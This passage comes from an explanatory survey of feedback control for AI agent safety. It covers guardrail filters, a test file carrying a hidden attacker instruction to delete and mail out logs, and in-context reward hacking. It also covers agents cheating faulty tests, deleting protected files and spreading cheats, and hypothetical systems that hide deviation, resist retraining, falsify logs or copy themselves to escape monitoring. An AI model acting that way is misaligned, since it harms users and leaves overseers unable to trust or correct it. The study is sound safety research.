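where R is the number of combinations of state and action with uncertain results, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Take two possible results, R = 100 and 95% confidence. If an action could cause harm but never did in 4,000 records, the filter treats the risk as 3.2%. With 400 records it uses 10.2%, and with too few records it assumes that harm is certain.

Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a simulated file system, using logs that contained no harmful episodes. Without the allowance, the filter estimated zero risk, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The version with the allowance prevented this by forbidding about 4% of the combinations. Baheri and Wei then applied the same filter to a scripted agent and six configurations of small Qwen2.5 language models. In some episodes, a file contained an attacker's hidden instruction to delete the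 production logs and mail them out. The largest model followed this instruction in 31 of 39 such episodes without the filter and in none with it, and the filter did not reduce the number of tasks the model completed. Across all seven controllers, 1,050 filtered episodes produced no harm, which supports an average harm rate below 0.29% at 95% confidence.

The filter sometimes made an agent more useful. One model tended to change file permissions before asking for confirmation. When the filter blocked this and prompted the model for another action, it asked for confirmation first, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%.

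The proof holds only if the chosen facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Logs can reveal a missing fact, as they did when Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, but they cannot show that no facts are missing. The proof also assumes that the agent can always halt safely, so it would not apply to ReGuard's car.

### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of ReGuard's experiments with current models, but several teams have built guardrails on the same idea of predicting consequences. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, give the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. Other programs depend on the old version, so this seemingly harmless step can break them, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the system. SafePred uses a language model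 to predict an action's immediate and later risks, and if they are too high, the agent has to revise its action or its plan. In its developers' tests, safety scores exceeded 97.6%. *DreamGuard* (2026) is closer to ReGuard because it predicts risk from a learned latent state, and each check takes only about 25 milliseconds.

In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues independently tested SafePred's approach in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. A language model predicted the consequences of each action the agent proposed, and the guardrail blocked actions with predicted violations until the agent proposed an acceptable one. The table shows results without and with the guardrail. Scores for software tasks run from 0 to 100.

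| Agent | Safety, software tasks | Completion, software tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail improved safety for all four agents on software tasks, but for only one in simulated households. It also used about 6 times as many tokens on software tasks and 3 times as many on household tasks. Predictions further ahead were less reliable. Because most actions were safe, a predictor could miss many of the risky ones and still have high overall accuracy.

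The predictions themselves probably did not cause all of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their content with irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score on software tasks rose further, from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule, so it can score well on safety for the same reason as an agent that refuses its tasks. However, these guardrails relied on a language model's general knowledge, and ReGuard's training on actual outcomes might produce better predictions.

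### What open-ended tasks lack

That training needs a reliable simulator, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have none. A driving simulator can calculate whether a car hits an obstacle, but simulating how a customer will react to an email is much harder. Even accurate simulation of each step does not prevent all violations. Zhao and colleagues tried each of Qwen3.5-27B's proposed actions in an isolated copy of the system and gave the agent the real result. The agent's safety score was 84.7, about the same as when the language model predicted the results, because violations still occurred later in the task.

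Many kinds of harm also have no natural measure of distance to failure. A car can be 3 metres from a wall and a shopping cart $3 under budget, but no obvious unit measures how close an agent is to misleading a customer or revealing a secret. A developer can score acceptable outcomes as +1 and failures as −1, but the switching rule then allows almost a 50% chance of failure unless the developer raises the threshold. If a classifier supplies a graded score instead, the guardrail depends on the classifier's accuracy, as the activation-steering methods do.

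The third missing ingredient is a way to recover from a mistake. A car can steer away from an obstacle, and a shopping agent can remove an item from the cart before checkout, but recovery may be impossible after a payment or a deletion. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always restore by deleting the latest text, from the outside world, where only some actions are reversible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that developers classify actions by whether a later action can compensate for them, and require explicit authorisation for those that nothing can undo, such as sending an email.

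Compensation can fail, for example when a shop refuses a refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a further danger in restoring an agent from a saved copy. If the copy was made just before a payment and contains no record of it, the agent may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 that offered any way to roll back an action.

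If an agent can safely wait, a guardrail can do something milder than block the task. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) adds the option of asking the user. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the guardrail sends the agent an explanation of what is wrong so that the agent can propose a safer action, which the guardrail also checks. Neither option would help the car, which can't safely wait because it travels 5 metres every half second.

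### When feedback makes an agent worse

The filters above treat the agent's proposals as given, but feedback the agent receives while working can make those proposals more harmful. In a 2024 study, Pan and colleagues called this *in-context reward hacking*. The model's weights stay fixed, but over successive rounds its outputs score better on a stated goal while causing more harm. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-4 agent in the 2024 study revised tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. A GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

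The *LCO* experiments reproduced the effect on GPT-4 and found it in two open models. Toxicity tended to rise in 76% of GPT-4's runs, 69% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 85% of Llama-3.1-405B's, whereas random drift would give about half. As a countermeasure, each model listed safety constraints before starting, then generated several candidates and combined the best. This cut GPT-4's figure to 37%. In separate tests with simulated tools, the share of GPT-4's runs with unsafe behaviour fell from 22% to 7%.

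In control terms, the feedback loop works but measures the wrong quantity, as it did for the car with the faulty speedometer. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave programming agents faulty feedback of this kind by swapping the expected answers of two tests in each problem. All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after receiving this feedback than on their first attempt. They often changed correct programs to fit the false answers. Claude's results got worse with each round of feedback, although they kept improving when the tests were correct.

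More recent models can still be vulnerable. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of agents based on GPT-5.6-luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

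Blocking bad actions may not be enough to stop such a spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated anyway. A filter for a team of agents may therefore need to control what enters their shared memory as well as what they do. In another experiment, a warning from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. But once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

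## Feedback through retraining and oversight

A guardrail can block an agent from deleting the wrong folder, but the agent may try again later. To remove the fault, someone has to learn about it and change the agent. This is also feedback, but it passes through incident reports, training runs and committees, so it takes weeks or years, while a guardrail acts in milliseconds.

### The outer loop

Self-driving cars operate in what the National Academies call an open world, where new kinds of objects keep appearing even under the conditions the designers planned for. The Academies' report therefore calls for an "outer loop" around the system. Thomas Dietterich, who sat on the report's committee, describes the steps in Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. The loop detects and characterises something new, people and software collect data about it, and engineers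 retrain and then revalidate the system.

Suppose a new kind of delivery tricycle appears in a city with 1,000 self-driving cars. The outer loop has the same parts as cruise control.

| Part | Cruise control | Retraining the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Speedometer | Novelty detector and incident reports |
| Controller | A formula for the throttle | Engineers who decide what to collect and change |
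| Actuator | Throttle | Retraining and a software update |
| Delay | A fraction of a second | Weeks or months |

If the engineers need 2 weeks to notice a pattern in the reports, 5 to collect and label images, 1 to retrain the model and 4 to revalidate it, the update arrives after 12 weeks. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 encounters one tricycle a week and mishandles 1 encounter in 200, the fleet mishandles 60 encounters in that time. The outer retraining loop cannot prevent these, so the faster wrappers have to keep the cars safe until the update arrives.

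The 12 weeks begin only when the sensor responds. If the network represents the tricycle as an ordinary bicycle, the novelty detector raises no alarm, and the first signal may be an accident. Reports of near misses, which the MIT engineer Jonathan How recommends in the same article, could start the loop earlier. Engineers can test the detector on unusual objects left out of training. But the result applies to future novelties only if the test objects are representative of them, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment.

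Retraining is also a less precise actuator than a throttle, because it can change the network's response to any input. Learning methods tend to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, so a network that learns about tricycles might get worse at recognising wheelchairs. Revalidation therefore has to repeat the old tests as well as add new ones. The National Academies recommend that a separate team revalidate the network with data it collects itself.

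Testing alone is unlikely to show that a retrained system is safe. According to George Pappas, who chaired the committee, machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% performance, while engineers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of about one in a billion. By the earlier calculation, demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion runs without a failure after every update. The safety argument therefore has to rest partly on components that retraining does not change, such as a verified fallback.

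### Does an AI system have to start out exactly right?

Engineers decide when to retrain the cars. Future AI systems may instead learn continuously while in use, or help design their own successors, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Many people who worry about this conclude that developers must give the first system exactly the right values, because a small error could grow with each generation.

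Millidge (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, compares setting an AI system's values only at the start to aiming a rocket at Mars and never correcting its course. Over a straight path of 500 million kilometres, an error of a thousandth of a degree causes a miss of 8,700 kilometres, more than the diameter of Mars. Spacecraft arrive because they measure and correct their deviation on the way. Millidge agrees that nobody could specify an AI system's values precisely enough at the start, but argues that developers could begin with a roughly well-behaved system and correct it after every round.

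A toy calculation shows the strength of this argument. Let e be the system's deviation from the intended behaviour, and suppose that each round of self-improvement multiplies it by 1.5, an invented figure. Developers measure the deviation as m and apply a correction of strength K:

e(k+1) = 1.5·e(k) − K·m(k).

Without correction, an initial deviation of 0.01 grows to 33 after 20 rounds. With accurate measurements and K = 1, the deviation halves every round, so even a deviation of 1 falls below 0.001 after ten rounds.

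The same equation shows what the developers need:

- **A reliable measure.** If their tests understate the deviation by 0.3, it settles at 0.6 instead of zero.
- **A correction that works.** It must remove more than half the deviation each round, or the deviation will not shrink. If it pushes the wrong way, the deviation grows faster than it would with no correction.
- **A loop faster than the drift.** If the measurements arrive one round late, K has to lie between 0.5 and 1. If they arrive two rounds late, no value of K works.

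A controller could cope with more delay by using an old measurement to predict the present deviation, but it would then need to know how fast the deviation grows.

Millidge suggests avoiding the delay by pausing the system after each round until the tests are finished. The equation depends on how many rounds pass before a correction, so a six-month pause does no harm if nothing changes during it. The engineers with the tricycles cannot do this, because traffic keeps changing while they work.

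### Objections to the feedback argument

Millidge proposes using evaluations, adversarial testing and interpretability methods as sensors, and retraining, activation steering and model editing as actuators. Most of these methods already exist. The objections concern whether they would work well enough during self-improvement.

One commenter on the post replied that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement. NASA can calculate a path to Mars and measure how far a spacecraft is from it, but no theory predicts how an AI system's values will change when it designs a successor. Millidge answered that simple controllers, such as thermostats, often work with crude models. This holds near the target, where small changes have roughly proportional effects. Another commenter doubted that self-improvement would stay in that region, because it proceeds in finite jumps and a system that crosses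 a capability threshold may behave quite differently.

The commenter also objected that no reliable measure of the deviation exists, and argued that if one did, developers could adjust the weights until the score was perfect and would not need control theory. The second claim seems too strong, because each new round could disturb the system again, and repeatedly measuring and correcting it is feedback. The lack of a reliable measure is harder to answer. If a model has ten harmful habits and the tests cover nine, developers can retrain until the tests find nothing, but nothing will then trigger a correction of the tenth. Retraining against a test can also teach a model to pass it without losing the habit it tests for.

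The most serious objection is that the main danger may be systems that have the wrong goals from the start, rather than small errors that grow. According to one commenter, pessimists expect early systems to have such goals and to accept correction only because they are too weak to resist it. A more capable system might hide its deviation or prevent retraining, so the sensor and the actuator would fail when developers most needed them. Millidge's plan relies on starting with a system that accepts correction and keeping it that way.

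The argument shows that initial values don't need to be exact if the loop works. Whether developers can build such a loop is an empirical question, and Millidge recommends trying it first on weaker systems and toy models of self-improvement.

### Should AI systems correct themselves without people?

The forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues against automating the whole loop, although this could make it faster. An open-loop system carries out a plan but cannot change it in response to the results, so a person has to make improvements and can apply judgement in doing so. A closed-loop system can optimise itself without this check. The post compares it to an automatic nuclear retaliation system, which is potentially much more dangerous than one in which a person makes the final decision to launch.

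The post proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AI systems that improve themselves or train others. It estimates the benefit at "perhaps" 20% more safety but gives no calculation. It also lists several problems with the proposal. For example, two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, and a language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour through its memory.

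One commenter objected that the proposal gains safety mainly by making the technology much less capable. The author agreed, describing it as a policy for deliberately reducing capabilities. Another commenter noted that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that engineers limit how fast, how far and in which direction these controllers may adjust the process. This is a good reason not to ban all closed loops. But nobody has a limit for changes to a language model's values comparable to the maximum temperature an engineer can set for a factory process.

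The same commenter proposed a narrower definition, in which a loop is closed only if an evaluation of the output returns to the system. Feeding a model its own text would not count, so a rule based on this definition would miss some drift. In Tacheny's experiment, for example, a model that repeatedly summarised and negated its own text, with nobody scoring its answers, never settled.

Automated correction can also make an error permanent. One commenter described a chatbot that researches factual questions, stores the answers and uses them to filter its future training text. If a stored answer is false, the filter rejects the texts that would correct it.

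The disagreement with Millidge is smaller than the titles suggest, since Millidge also expects people to take part in the control loop if each round takes weeks or months. People would be hard to include if rounds took minutes and nobody could pause the system. Developers would then have to either slow the process down or trust the automated tests.

### Perrier's model of training as control

Perrier wants to formalise such loops mathematically and proposes an *Alignment Control Stack* of ten layers, from computer hardware at the bottom to society at the top. Training is in layer 5 and the model's behaviour is in layer 6. Researchers would state which layer each safety measure acts on and how it affects the other layers. For instance, badly chosen training data in layer 5 can undermine a good output filter in layer 6.

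A toy model connects these two layers. Let w be the list of the model's weights, u the update that the developers apply and y a behaviour score, such as toxicity:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t),  y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t).

Here ξ is random noise from training, v is noise in the score, and the *read-out* c states how much each weight contributes to the score. Perrier looks for updates that keep the weights close to a target w\* without being needlessly large. The cost at each step is

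(w − w\*)ᵀQ(w − w\*) + uᵀRu,

where Q sets the penalty for deviation and R the penalty for large updates.

This is a linear-quadratic problem, which has an exact solution. The best update is a fixed gain times the deviation from w\*. (The paper's printed formula leaves out w\*, so it would drive the weights to zero.) With a single weight and Q = R = 1, the controller removes 62% of the deviation at each step. Raising R to 4 lowers this to 39%.

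Perrier assumes that the controller cannot read the weights directly, so a Kalman filter estimates them from the scores. With one weight, c = 1 and equal noise in training and scoring, the filter moves its estimate 62% of the way towards each new score. The separation principle, a standard theorem, lets an engineer design the filter and the controller independently and still get the best combination.

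### What the toy model takes for granted

When there is more than one weight, the score alone cannot determine them. Suppose there are two weights, c is (1, 1) and w\* is (2, 1). The target score is then 3, but the weights (5, −2) also give 3, because the score measures only the sum of the weights. If training adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight at each update, the difference between the weights will typically have drifted by about 14 after 10,000 updates, even if the controller has kept the score near its target. In such cases, Perrier's equation for the filter's steady state has no solution, because the uncertainty about the difference keeps growing.

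Developers can avoid this by reading the weights from the file. But then they need w\*, the weights that produce good behaviour, and anyone who knew w\* could load it in a single step. The controller would approach w\* gradually only because of the penalty on large updates.

The read-out c is also hard to obtain. If a score varies smoothly with a network's output, an engineer can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it. These effects change as the weights change, whereas Perrier's c is constant. More importantly, somebody has to choose a score that measures the harm in question, and the steering experiments showed how much a classifier can miss. Assuming that c and w\* are known therefore takes for granted most of what Millidge's critics dispute.

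Perrier discusses related objections, including that AI systems are too complex to model and that any formal target has gaps that the system can exploit. Perrier replies that robust control can allow for uncertainty and for attempts to game the objective. But robust methods protect against errors within a range the engineer has specified, and a system that exploits a gap usually does something outside that range.

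The toy model still helps locate assumptions. As Perrier notes, a guarantee about outputs has to cover both the randomness in the model's answers and the uncertainty about its weights. Perrier's position paper has no experiments on a real network.

### Oversight as a hierarchy of control loops

The upper layers of Perrier's stack contain companies, regulators and laws. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes these layers more fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), which treats safety as a hierarchy of control loops. Legislatures and regulators pass laws and standards down to companies, managers pass policies and procedures down to operators, and operators control the machine. Incident reports, audits and test results travel back up. Every controller in the hierarchy needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and a model of what it controls. A manager's model is a set of beliefs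 about, for example, how well the staff maintain their safety equipment.

Accidents often happen because one of these models is out of date. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, which operators used to warm up the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the test, and the belief that the two did not react persisted despite similar incidents at other Shell sites. During a restart they reacted, and the reactor exploded even though the protection devices worked as designed. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. A company that updates a learned component without revalidating it repeats the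 mistake of not retesting the catalyst.

Delay affects these loops too. Leveson observes that standards can take years to develop and may lag behind current technology. One remedy is to give more responsibility to lower levels, which receive information sooner. Another is to combine a fast, rough measurement with a slow, accurate one. Water companies, for example, measure leftover chlorine for a quick sign of contamination and analyse samples for a more reliable result. An AI developer could similarly run short automated tests after every training round and a longer independent evaluation before release.

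### The European Union's late standards

The EU's AI Act shows how long the downward part of such a loop can take. The law sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into specifications engineers can follow. A company that meets an officially published standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

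EU legislators responded in July 2026 by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the timetable. It cites the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for listed high-risk uses now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. This was feedback, since legislators saw a problem and corrected the plan, but the correction came almost a year after the second missed deadline.

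These delays concern only the first set of instructions. If a standard proves inadequate, regulators will have to collect evidence from deployed systems, revise the standard and wait for companies to adapt. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, which include most large language models. Instead, it pointed companies to a code of practice, which provides guidance sooner but does not bring the presumption of compliance.

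### When AI systems can affect their overseers

A 2026 essay that shares the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies the hierarchy to AI and argues that capable agents could act on any of the levels meant to control them. An agent that falsifies its logs cuts off the developer's feedback, and one that copies itself to other computers escapes monitoring. Unlike cars, AI systems could also influence regulators through lobbying, or voters through propaganda.

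Some of this could happen without any agent intending it. If AI systems take over most of a company's research, fewer employees will be left who might notice a problem or report it outside the company. The essay also describes ways AI could strengthen oversight, such as tracing which system took an action or helping governments anticipate new technology. These tools would add little protection if they shared the faults of the systems they monitored. A developer whose model writes and grades its own safety tests is relying on the controlled system to measure itself, which the National Academies' separate verification team is meant to prevent.
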